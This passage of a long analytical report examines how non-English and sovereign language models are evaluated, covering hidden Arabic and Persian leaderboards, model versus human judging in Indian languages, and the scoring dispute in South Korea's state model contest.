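The average drop is 19.8 points. This is the closest these leaderboards come to a measured gap between public and hidden scores, but it doesn't measure contamination, because the first set was still hidden when developers built these models. The tested version of GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, before AraGen existed, and its score fell by more than the average. Inception attributes the drop to harder questions, which is consistent with this. Inception had also reworded the judge's instructions, but the new wording slightly raised most scores on the new questions.

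The ranking changed much less than the scores. Only five of the 45 possible pairs of models changed order. Three of those changes occurred because GPT-4o and the two Claude Sonnet models swapped places. Inception was still investigating why GPT-4o rose from fourth to second.

The released questions do make a proper measurement possible. An evaluator could take one group of models built before the release and another built after it, and test both groups on the released set and on the current hidden set:

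gap = (newer − older, on released questions) − (newer − older, on hidden questions)

Harder questions would lower both groups' scores, so most of that effect would cancel out. A clearly positive gap would suggest that the newer models had trained on the released questions. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The organisers of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard compared five models' rankings on their own public tests, on AraGen and on a permanently private leaderboard from the company Scale. Llama 3.3 70B ranked first on the public tests and AraGen and third on Scale's leaderboard, but five models are too few to detect contamination.

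### BALSAM: old questions in a new hiding place

BALSAM has over a hundred times as many hidden questions as AraGen. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) describes 37,419 test questions covering tasks from summarising to grammar correction, with another 15,742 for development. Only a small group can see the final test, and most of the team know only the raw questions they contributed.

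Most of the questions are not new, however. The team sampled 68 datasets from a public collection and translated 483 from English. It wrote only 16 new datasets, with 1,755 prompts in total. Even if the hidden test included all of these prompts, they would make up less than 5% of it. Hiding the test conceals which questions the team chose and how it worded them, but not their sources, so a model may have trained on the originals, and memorised answers can carry over into another language.

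The team's checks found duplicates in 7% of the datasets and formatting problems in about 17%. Sixteen annotators then read random samples and found problems in 10% of the datasets, which the team corrected or removed.

The scoring had a larger problem. The team first used ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words an answer shares with the reference answer. The small Arabic model SILMA-9B tied for first place, ahead of GPT-4o. This surprised the team, so it read some of the answers. For a question whose answer was Paris, SILMA-9B gave only that word, while other models wrote correct sentences and lost marks for the extra words.

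Three people then marked 22 models' answers to 254 questions. The two word-counting measures barely correlated with the human marks (0.11 and 0.13), while scores from a model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a correlation of 0.92. When the models were ranked by the judge's scores, SILMA-9B fell to 17th of 22 and GPT-4o came first.

The new judge, also a Google model, may be biased towards Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it ranked second and human markers ranked seventh. The difference could also arise because the humans marked only a small sample.

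Some of BALSAM's tests are also very short, despite the benchmark's overall size. Its published average gives 13 categories equal weight, and one of them, on whether one sentence follows from another, has only 14 questions. If Gemini had earned full marks instead of zero on two more of those questions, its average would have been higher than GPT-4o's.

### QIMMA: an audit instead of a secret

TII took the opposite approach with QIMMA. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) combined 14 existing tests into about 52,000 questions and checked them before testing any model. Two large models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3, scored each question on ten criteria. According to Hugging Face's *QIMMA قِمّة ⛰*, the team dropped a question if both models scored it below 7, and if only one did, native speakers decided whether to keep it.

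The audit removed 588 questions, or 1.1%, from the 12 sources outside programming. ArabicMMLU lost the most, 436 of its 14,163 questions, including more than 80% of those in some subjects. Some questions had no correct option, and others referred to a missing table. In a test of Arab culture, a few answer keys treated stereotypes about whole nations as facts.

The audit probably missed some errors. People read only the questions a model had flagged, and AlQadi and colleagues don't report having anyone check a random sample of the rest. The 1.1% removal rate therefore isn't comparable with the Icelandic results, where people read every sampled question.

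The team was at least willing to find fault with its own institute's work, rewriting 88% and 81% of the prompts in two programming tests that TII had adapted into Arabic. No Falcon model appears in the paper's main results or in the top ten in April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B led with 68.1, followed by the Arabic models Karnak (66.2) and Jais-2-70B (65.8).

QIMMA publishes every model's answer to every question, and some results need checking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 32.1, the lowest score in the paper's main table, and AlQadi and colleagues attribute this to limited Arabic. But the model scored below 20% on three multiple-choice tests, which is worse than guessing at random among five options. The scoring method is a likelier cause, since it allowed no reasoning on multiple-choice questions.

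Readers can also find simpler mistakes. The top-ten table lists Qwen2.5-32B at 93.1 on a poetry test where no other model exceeds 61. The model's published average is correct only if its poetry score was about 60, so the 93.1 is probably a copying error.

### Forty-one models on private Persian tests

*MELAC* (Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a private collection of 19 Persian test sets, with about 66,000 questions in total, and reports results for 41 models. Several of the researchers work at Part AI Research Center, which built two of the models, Dorna and Dorna2.

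As with BALSAM, many of the questions were already public in some form. Three-quarters come from one set, Expert-Eval, for which 30 typists copied university entrance papers, olympiad problems and professional exams from online files. Retyping scanned pages gives some protection, because a model can't learn from an image that hasn't been turned into text, but exam questions often circulate in other copies. The team took other sets from Persian websites and adapted six from English tests with the help of an OpenAI model and human reviewers.

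The two question sets most likely to be new to every model are small. Three experts with doctorates in law wrote 300 questions on Iranian law, and clergymen wrote 175 on the rules of Shia and Sunni Islam and Zoroastrianism. These sets were also the hardest: only GPT-4.1 averaged more than 50% on the two, with 52.8%, and many models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With so few questions, GPT-4.1's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged 49.4%, is within the margin of error. Low scores on these sets also don't show that contamination raised scores on others, because Iranian law may be harder for these models than general knowledge.

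Across all the sets, GPT-4o came first with 72.6, and the best downloadable model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 60.4. Farsi and colleagues had commercial models choose an option and return it in a fixed format, but scored downloadable models by likelihood, with no reasoning. This difference in scoring may explain some of the 12-point gap.

Comparisons among the downloadable models are fairer. In these, Part's Dorna averaged 45.3, against 48.3 for the Llama model it was built from, and Dorna2 also scored lower than the matching Llama model. The team suggests that Dorna's training left out reasoning and mathematics.

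### How a hidden test works

1. The custodian, meaning the organisation that keeps the test, collects questions and answers. It may publish some practice examples to show the format.
2. A developer submits a model, either as weights that the custodian runs on its own computers or as the address of an online interface.
3. The custodian's program sends the model each question and collects the replies.
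4. A program or a model judge marks the replies against the hidden answers.
5. The custodian publishes the average scores but keeps the questions.

Questions can leak at the third step if the custodian uses an interface, because every question then goes to a server that the developer or a hosting company controls. A custodian that has the weights can keep the questions on its own computers. BALSAM lets developers register a model by giving the address of their own interface. Farsi and colleagues sent their private questions to OpenAI and Google to test eight commercial models. A company's terms determine whether it may keep such requests or train on them, but outsiders can't see whether it follows those terms.

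Marking can leak the reference answers as well as the questions, because the judge model receives both. AraGen's judge sends them to Anthropic if the organisers use its commercial service, and BALSAM sends them to Google's Gemini. Each company also has models on the leaderboard that its own model marks. There is no evidence that either company trained on this material, but a judge that the custodian can run itself would remove the risk. Inception tried Llama 3.1 405B as a judge and found it nearly as consistent as Claude, but it agreed less well with the human marker.

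If the organisation that holds the hidden questions also builds models, its staff can read questions that rival developers can't. Inception could in principle tune Jais on AraGen's questions, and BALSAM's contributors include people from the institutes behind Fanar and ALLaM. The results show no sign of such tuning. No Jais model was in AraGen's top ten in March 2025, and Fanar and Jais came 15th and 16th of 22 on BALSAM.

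### What repeated submissions reveal

Each published score reveals a little about the hidden answers. On any test, a developer that submits many versions and keeps the best one gains from luck, but a dishonest developer can gain much more. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes/no questions and allows five submissions a week, the limit that the organisers of version 2 of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard set to share out computing time. Over a year, the developer submits 260 sets of random answers, each of which scores about 50%.

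By luck, some sets score slightly above half and others slightly below. The developer reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, which puts them above half too. On average, each set is now right on about 51.3% of the questions. The developer then answers each question by majority vote among the 260 sets. A small advantage adds up over many votes, and the expected score is

Φ(√(2k/(πn))) = Φ(√(520/(1,000π))) ≈ 66%

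where k is the number of submissions, n the number of questions, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The "model" has gained 16 points without understanding a single question. The trick needs exact scores and an interface that can recognise each question when it comes up again. Custodians can make it harder by allowing fewer submissions, rounding the scores, or testing only models whose weights they run themselves.

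### The price of secrecy

Outsiders can't correct questions or answers that they can't see. In the Persian study, GPT-4.1 scored 25.3% on school mathematics, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano scored 58.4%. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at arithmetic. GPT-4.1 may have written out its working when the scoring program accepted only a number. It would have ranked first overall if it had matched GPT-4o's 73.1% in mathematics. GPT-4.1's replies would probably show what went wrong, but outsiders can't rerun the test to get them.

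A similar fault on a public leaderboard was easier to trace. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models on open tests, and its first version left out the passages that some ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA questions refer to. In June 2026 the organisers published a correction with links to the code changes.

Hidden questions make it hard to agree on whether a test has been checked. AlQadi and colleagues list BALSAM as having no quality validation, although the BALSAM paper describes three stages of checks. They list AraGen the same way, although QIMMA's own launch post describes AraGen as validated. Their audit could cover only public tests, so it didn't settle either disagreement.

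AraGen keeps each question set secret while it is in use and opens it to inspection afterwards. When Inception retired the first set, it released the questions, the models' replies and the judge's marks, so anyone could look for errors in the old ranking. But inspection comes too late for anyone who relied on the scores in the meantime, and each new set may differ in difficulty, as the 20-point drop showed. Keeping some old questions hidden and reusing them in the next set would help to compare scores across the two sets, though those questions would have longer to leak.

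Replacing the questions is also a lot of work. An undated copy of Inception's *Multilingual Leaderboards* shows AraGen on its third set of questions, with the first two public. If that is still the current set, the organisers are far behind their plan, which would have used up eight sets between December 2024 and December 2026.

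## India: scores given by models and by speakers

AraGen and BALSAM use models to judge Arabic answers, and the main language claim for one of India's best-known sovereign models also relies on a model judge. In early 2026 the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI reported that its largest model had won 90% of comparisons in Indian languages, as judged by Google's Gemini 3. Other Indian projects have asked speakers of the languages to judge instead, and the speakers have sometimes picked a different winner.

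### Sarvam's own test

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* presents two models the company trained from scratch in India. Kanchwala writes in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Sarvam trained the larger one on chips it got at a 40% discount through the IndiaAI Mission.

Sarvam tested general ability with well-known English tests and compared its models with named rivals, including models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. In its tables, several of these rivals scored higher on some tests. Sarvam made at least one mistake in reporting its results. The text gives the 30B model 88.3% on AIME 2025, while the table gives 80.0%. The higher figure is the 105B model's score, and an early version of Sarvam AI's documentation page *Sarvam-105B* lists 88.3% for both models.

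For Indian languages, the company wrote its own test:

1. It started with 110 English prompts, 50 of them general chat and 20 each in science, mathematics and coding.
2. It had each prompt translated into the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Each translation came in the language's own script and in Latin letters, which many Indians use for messages. That makes 4,840 versions.
3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote reference answers in English.
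4. Gemini 3 compared two models' answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and verbosity. It used the reference answers only to judge usefulness.

The 105B model won 90% of comparisons overall and 84% in science, mathematics and coding. The 30B model won 89% overall and 87% in those subjects. The text does not name the models they beat, so readers can't tell how impressive the wins are. They also can't conclude that the smaller model is better in those subjects, because it may have faced weaker opponents.

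As with MGSM's translations, the 4,840 versions are not independent evidence. If they were, the 95% margin of error around a score of 90% would be less than 1 point. If a model's result on a prompt were the same in every language and script, the test would have only 110 independent questions and the margin would be 5.6 points. The true margin is between these two figures.

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a review of Indian models, lists Sarvam's test as IndiVibe, apparently its name, and describes it as a "human-preference evaluation", although a model made the choices. The mistake is easy to make because a win rate looks the same whether people or a model chose the winners.

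### A new version under the old name

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released Sarvam-105B-1711, a new set of weights. 葉 (2026) reported in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* that the new version scored 79.1 for Indian languages in the company's internal tests, up from 30.1 for the earlier version. The earlier version had won 90% of comparisons on a previous measure from the same company. The 90% and the 30.1 could both be correct, since the tests differ, but few readers of the first announcement would have guessed how much the model could improve.

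Kanchwala quotes an X user's comparison on eight tests of conversational agents. The new version's average of 73.9 was 0.1 points below that of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, and 7.6 points above that of GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI. Sarvam acknowledges in its model card that its results come from internal testing.

Customers who request "sarvam-105b" now get the new weights, but Sarvam AI still advertises the first release's 90% win rate and other scores on its *Sarvam-105B* page.

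### What outsiders have measured

No outsider appears to have repeated Sarvam's comparison, although the company published the prompts. Some outside evidence exists on other tasks. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested models on turning questions into database queries, which a program can check by running them. Sarvam 105B answered 20.0% of the questions correctly in English and an average of 13.0% in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu.

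That 7-point drop is much smaller than the 18.6 points that Google's Gemma 3 27B lost, and close to the 6.5 points that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost. It only weakly supports Sarvam's claim to handle Indian languages well, because Sarvam's model started at 20%, so it had few points to lose, and it lost about a third of them.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) tested both Sarvam models and models from Google, Alibaba and Nvidia, using the same software for prompts and scoring. The software is public, so other researchers can add models or check the results. Developers have had no such common standard. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that Sarvam reports results on the Indian-language test MILU for its 30B model but not for its 105B model. IndicParam, another test that covers the 30B model,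 has co-authors from BharatGen, which is linked to a competing model.

### From votes to a ranking

In pairwise grading, a judge sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is its share of wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win. The win rate depends on the opponents, so a leaderboard needs a way to allow for who played whom. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R such that

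P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 225 of 300, and A never meets C. Software then looks for the ratings that make these votes most likely. With B fixed at 1,000, the results are:

| Model | Votes won | Win rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 60% | 1,070 |
| B | 265 of 400 | 66% | 1,000 |
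| C | 75 of 300 | 25% | 809 |

B has the highest win rate because it mostly played the weak model C, but A has the highest rating because it beat B. The ratings predict that A would beat C about 82% of the time. A model that beat a single rival 90% of the time would be rated about 380 points above it. Placing Sarvam's 90% win rate on such a scale would require knowing which models it was compared with.

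*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a tiny share of the votes from rankings of this kind can change which model comes first.

### Pariksha: 90,000 judgements by speakers

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of human and model judges in Indian languages. Researchers at Microsoft and Karya, an Indian company that pays people for data work, tested 30 models in ten languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts for each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Telugu prompt asked why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

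Karya's workers, many from rural and marginalised communities, compared pairs of answers on their phones without seeing the models' names. They also rated single answers for language, quality and made-up information. Three people judged each item, which produced about 90,000 judgements. GPT-4 judged the same items.

The table gives Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely the two rankings agreed. The average for pairwise comparisons was 0.76, which means that people and GPT-4 ordered about one pair of models in eight differently.

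| Language | Models | Pairwise comparisons | Tau, pairwise | Tau, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 20 | 4,180 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Telugu | 15 | 2,310 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Bengali | 15 | 2,310 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Malayalam | 14 | 2,002 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Kannada | 14 | 2,002 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Tamil | 14 | 2,002 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Odia | 14 | 2,002 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Gujarati | 13 | 1,715 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
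| Punjabi | 13 | 1,715 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Marathi | 12 | 1,452 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B ranked highest in most languages. Models tuned on Indian text generally beat the small open models they were built on, but not the top two. PULI Trio-Q Chat had a similar result in Hungary.

On individual comparisons, the workers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.54), and GPT-4 agreed with their majority nearly as well (0.49). On single answers, GPT-4's agreement with the majority was much lower (0.31), falling to 0.24 for the cultural prompts.

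The number of judgements makes the study look more precise than it is. The study compared each pair of models on the same 20 prompts, so the rankings are reliable for those prompts but may not hold for others.

### Where the model judge went wrong

As a judge, GPT-4 favoured its own answers. It rose by an average of 1.4 places, the largest gain among the 11 models tested in most of the languages.

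GPT-4 was also worse than people at noticing errors. When the workers had found made-up information in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Watts and colleagues also report that it missed grammatical mistakes in Indian languages and gave higher scores overall than people did.

When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. Replacing a model judge with people therefore doesn't remove the bias toward longer answers.

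Earlier studies had found that model judges often prefer whichever answer comes first. In Pariksha, GPT-4 and the workers each kept the same verdict more than 90% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped. Evaluators can guard against this bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. Sarvam's release doesn't mention doing this.

Gemini 3 is far newer than the GPT-4 version used in Pariksha and probably makes fewer of these errors. Any bias towards its own style would help Google's models, not Sarvam's. A different bias could help Sarvam, which trained its models partly with rewards for formatting, structure and overall quality. A model judge may also give higher scores for these qualities.

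### Models that write and grade their own tests

In languages with little text, developers may be tempted to let a model write the questions as well as grade the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations.

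The table gives each model's average place among the three, where 1 is best.

| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Every model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues measure this bias as a model's place on its own test minus its average place on the other two tests. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55, or about half a place in its favour.

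To separate writing from grading, the team had an independent program score the translations. The bias shrank to between −0.09 and −0.24, so grading accounted for only part of it. The rest probably arises because a model with a weak command of a language repeats its own stock phrases, which it then translates better than other models do. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias.

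When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias nearly disappeared. This counts in favour of Sarvam's method, which started from English prompts. Frontier models also ranked three weaker open models consistently, except that GPT favoured one of them.

The study covers only three models and treats the other two models' scores as correct. If those two share a bias, the calculation won't show it.

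### Samiksha: a different winner

Prompts that start from English may not be what Indian users would ask. Karya and Microsoft took a different approach in a later project, Samiksha, with the Collective Intelligence Project. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team first interviewed five health organisations about the questions people bring to them. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions, 270 each in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One of the questions was whether papaya leaves cure dengue, as the asker had heard.

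The team tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Sarvam-M, which has 24 billion parameters. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* explains that the company adapted its model from an existing open one. Twenty-three paid native speakers compared the answers, and GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also acted as judges.

The speakers ranked Qwen3 first in all three languages, though only slightly ahead in Malayalam. GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first in all three. A developer that used GPT-4o as its only judge could therefore have claimed first place for a model that speakers ranked second. As a judge, Sarvam-M gave the highest win rate to Qwen3 rather than to itself. Sarvam-M is about a tenth of Qwen3's size, so second place was still a respectable result.

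When rating single answers, the two model judges' scores correlated much more strongly with each other (about 0.40) than with people's scores (about 0.13). Adding a second model judge may therefore increase agreement without bringing the result closer to what speakers think. The low correlation with people is partly due to the judges giving nearly every answer a high score, which left little variation to compare. BALSAM's judge had reference answers to mark against, and its scores were much closer to human marks.

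### AI4Bharat's public arena

Pariksha and Samiksha paid a chosen group to judge answers to a fixed set of questions, but AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, opened voting to everyone in November 2025. Khan (2025) explains in *Indic LLM-Arena* that visitors type or speak a prompt in any language or mixture of languages, see answers from two unnamed models and vote. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a ranking.

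New prompts arrive constantly, so developers can't train on a fixed list. Google Cloud supports the arena, and Google's models are obvious candidates for it, but hiding the models' names from voters limits any effect of that support on their votes. Khan promised a leaderboard once there were enough votes, but gave no vote counts by language.

If speakers prefer one model to another 55% of the time, a lead of 35 rating points, about 780 votes between the two are needed to detect the difference reliably. Doing that separately in 22 languages takes about 17,000 votes for a single pair of models. Votes comparing each model with the same other models help, but a usable ranking could still take a long time in a language with few volunteers.

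A few enthusiasts can also dominate the voting in a small language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the public data from Arena, the best-known international voting site, doesn't identify voters, and that one person may have voted many times. If one person casts 200 of 780 votes, the ranking partly reflects that person's taste. Even paid studies can run short of raters. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) had only one native speaker each for Hindi, Telugu and Kannada in Latin letters, so it could not measure whether speakers of the same language agreed.

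Visitors to an arena are self-selected and probably use chatbots more than most Indians do. Paid participants may not be representative either. The 15 people who wrote Samiksha's questions were aged 19 to 36, and all but one had been to university.

### What votes cost and what they reward

Pariksha paid workers 10 rupees per judgement, and each judgement took about five minutes. At that rate, its 90,000 judgements took some 7,500 hours and cost about 900,000 rupees (roughly $11,000 at the time), excluding the cost of training and managing the workers. Volunteers cost nothing, but someone has to keep every model running while they vote. A community arena for Basque, described in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), needed 11 high-end chips to run its 19 models.

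Votes work best when people can judge an answer just by reading or hearing it, as native listeners can when they decide whether a voice sounds natural. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of computer-generated speech in ten Indian languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in nine of them, and Sarvam's Bulbul V3 Beta and two other commercial systems competed for the places below it.

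Facts are harder to judge. Pariksha's workers preferred friendly, well-formatted answers in everyday language, and had to search the web to check whether an answer was made up. Samiksha's raters judged accuracy by whether the information seemed trustworthy based on their general knowledge. Raters could therefore prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, so someone with medical training also needs to check health answers.

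## South Korea: a state competition with outside evaluators

In the Indian studies, speakers and model judges sometimes chose different winners, but nobody lost funding as a result. In South Korea, the government combines benchmark results, experts' marks and users' ratings into one score, which decides which companies keep state support for their models. In August 2026 it eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up whose Motif 3 model had scored about 10 points or more above each of the other three entrants on an international index.

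### The contest

The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the contest, known by its shortened Korean name, Dokpamo. The entrants build foundation models, general-purpose models that others can build products on, and the ministry drops the weakest teams after each round. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that the first five teams included Naver Cloud and NC AI, which were eliminated in January 2026. The government then drew criticism for changing its rules to let in another team. Motif won that place and joined LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, whose Solar Open model had just faced the copying accusation that the accuser withdrew.

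Each team that passes the second round gets six months' use of computer chips, worth about 40 billion won, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

An entrant could earn 100 points in that round. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, sets out how the ministry divided them:

- The Intelligence Index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis was worth 25 points.
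- A benchmark from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, was worth 15.
- Ten outside experts awarded up to 35: 10 for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for expected impact. Five of the ten came from universities, three from industry and two from research institutes.
- Users awarded up to 25. Forty-nine heads of AI start-ups gave 15 of these, and 185 members of the public gave the other 10.

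The table shows the results the ministry eventually released, as reported by 김 (2026) in *베일 벗은 독파모 AI 평가 점수...전문가·국민 평가가 승패 갈랐다*. The first row also gives each model's original score on the index.

| Item | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, original score | 100 | 35 | 37 | 31 | 47 |
| Intelligence Index, contest points | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
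| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif came first on the index and last on everything else.

### How 47 points became 11.9

The simplest way to turn an index score into contest points is

contest points = 25 × index score/100

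which is the same as multiplying the score by 0.25. 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, gives Motif's score to one decimal place as 47.4, and 47.4 × 0.25 = 11.85, which rounds to 11.9. LG's 31 gives 7.75, or 7.8. SK Telecom's points fit the same rule, and so do Upstage's if its score before rounding was just under 37.5. Motif's 16-point lead over LG therefore became a lead of 11.9 − 7.8 = 4.1 points.

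Motif objected that this shrank a large difference in performance. But any item worth a quarter of the total would have shrunk it by the same amount, and the index still separated the four teams the most. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 4.1 points on the index, compared with 3.2 among the start-up heads, 2.4 among the experts, 1.9 among the public and 0.7 on the NIA benchmark. The experts had 35 points to give but scored all four teams within a narrow range, so they influenced the order less than a 35-point share would normally allow.

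There is a better version of Motif's complaint. No entrant scored even half marks on the index, so more than half of its 25 points were out of reach for everyone. The ministry could instead have given the leading model all 25 points and the others a proportionate share. That would have changed who went out:

| Team | Published total | Total if the index leader received all 25 points |
|---|---|---|
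| SK Telecom | 70.6 | 80.3 |
| Upstage | 69.9 | 80.2 |
| Motif | 65.8 | 78.9 |
| LG | 69.0 | 77.6 |

Both methods are defensible. Under the ministry's, an index point adds the same amount to a team's score regardless of which other teams enter, while under the alternative an exceptionally good model lowers all its rivals' totals. But the choice between them decided whether Motif or LG left the contest, even though the index was worth 25 points either way. The organiser therefore has to fix the conversion formula in advance as well as the weights, because once the scores are known, everyone can work out which team each formula would eliminate.

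The ministry says it agreed the criteria with the entrants and announced them beforehand. It is unclear whether the criteria included the formula, since Motif asked for an explanation of it after the result.

The columnist 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, defends the smaller gap as a correction for uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly what a difference of 16 index points means in practice. This is a good reason to give the index a modest weight, and the column suggests 20 to 30% for an outside measure of this kind. But multiplying by 0.25 doesn't correct for uncertainty, because it shrinks real differences and random error equally.

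### An English index and a Korean benchmark

Artificial Analysis ran the index tests itself at the ministry's request, so the scores were not self-reported. The version it used in August combined nine tests, which 서 (2026) lists in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*. They include GPQA Diamond and other science questions, programming tasks, long documents, and simulated office and banking work that requires software tools. Agent tasks, where a model carries out a job in several steps, made up 34% of the index, coding and scientific reasoning 24% each, and general knowledge and related abilities the remaining 18%.

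Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the index as mainly text-based and in English, and cautions that it may not apply directly to every use. The company tests models in other languages separately. A Korean model can therefore score well on the index even if it writes poor Korean and can't answer questions about Korean law.

The NIA benchmark was meant to reflect use in Korea. It covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction following. Korean was only one of seven fields, so a total score can't show how well a model handles the language. The ministry does not appear to have published scores for each field, the number of questions, or whether any were hidden.

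It is hard to say what last place on this benchmark means without knowing the number of questions. Motif earned 85% of the available points and SK Telecom 89%. If points are the share of correct answers, that gap would be about three times its standard error on a test of 1,000 questions, too large to be luck, but within the margin of error on a test of 300. Motif's gap to LG was 0.1 points, less than 1% of the maximum, and would be within the margin of error on either test.

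All four models also scored at least 85% of the maximum, so the benchmark could not separate them by much. It was the only benchmark in the contest with a field for Korean, but it could reduce Motif's lead over SK Telecom by only 0.7 points.

Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, nevertheless accepted the NIA result. He told 김 that the company had less Korean data than its rivals and lacked the capacity to perfect its Korean as well, because it had decided that AI companies ultimately have to compete globally. That strategy is reasonable for a start-up but awkward in a contest for a national model, since Chae and colleagues' definition of a sovereign model includes training data from local sources.

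The two benchmarks may have disagreed because they tested different abilities. The choice of test mattered a lot for LG, which led the first round's benchmarks with 33.6 points out of 40 but came last on the index in the second round.

### The users' scores

At the briefing on the result, the second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters that no single part of the evaluation had been decisive. The full scores partly support him. Motif still comes last if any one of the five items is left out. Without the public's ratings, which Ryu had specifically said did not affect the outcome, Motif finishes 1.3 points behind LG.

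But the 25 points from the two groups of users did decide who was eliminated. On benchmark and expert scores alone, Upstage had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, so Motif would have come second and LG would have been eliminated.

Between the rounds, the ministry raised the number of points experts could award for usefulness and impact from 10 to 15. This change cannot explain the result, because Motif would still have finished 0.8 points behind LG even if it had matched LG's score from the experts.

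The users' low marks for Motif are unlikely to be due to chance. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points on the 10-point scale, the average of 185 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.15. Motif's average was 1.6 points below the next lowest. The ministry drew 200 people at random from about 1,400 volunteers, matched them to the population by age and sex, and checked them for conflicts of interest. It also excluded voters who gave one company full marks or the lowest possible mark.

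None of this would remove a bias that most of the raters shared. The raters knew which company had made each model, and SK Telecom and LG are household names in Korea. In Pariksha, Karya's workers never saw the models' names. *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry has refused to hide the models' names since the first round because a user can identify a model just by asking it questions. That is true when users chat freely with a model, but the ministry could have shown them unlabeled answers to a fixed set of questions.

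Fame probably doesn't fully explain the ratings. Upstage is also a start-up, and the public gave it 7.3, close to LG's 7.6. The start-up heads, who are less likely to judge a model by its brand, also put Motif last, by 2.4 points out of 15. An anonymous member of a competing team told 이 that name recognition had not necessarily influenced the ratings, but that nobody could rule it out.

The ratings may also have reflected the service around each model. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) quotes Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, who points out that the interface and any connected tools affect how usable a model seems. Park proposes recording the exact version and system that users tried, so that others can check the result later. Otherwise, an established company could score well because it has a better app.

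### AfterQuery and the index

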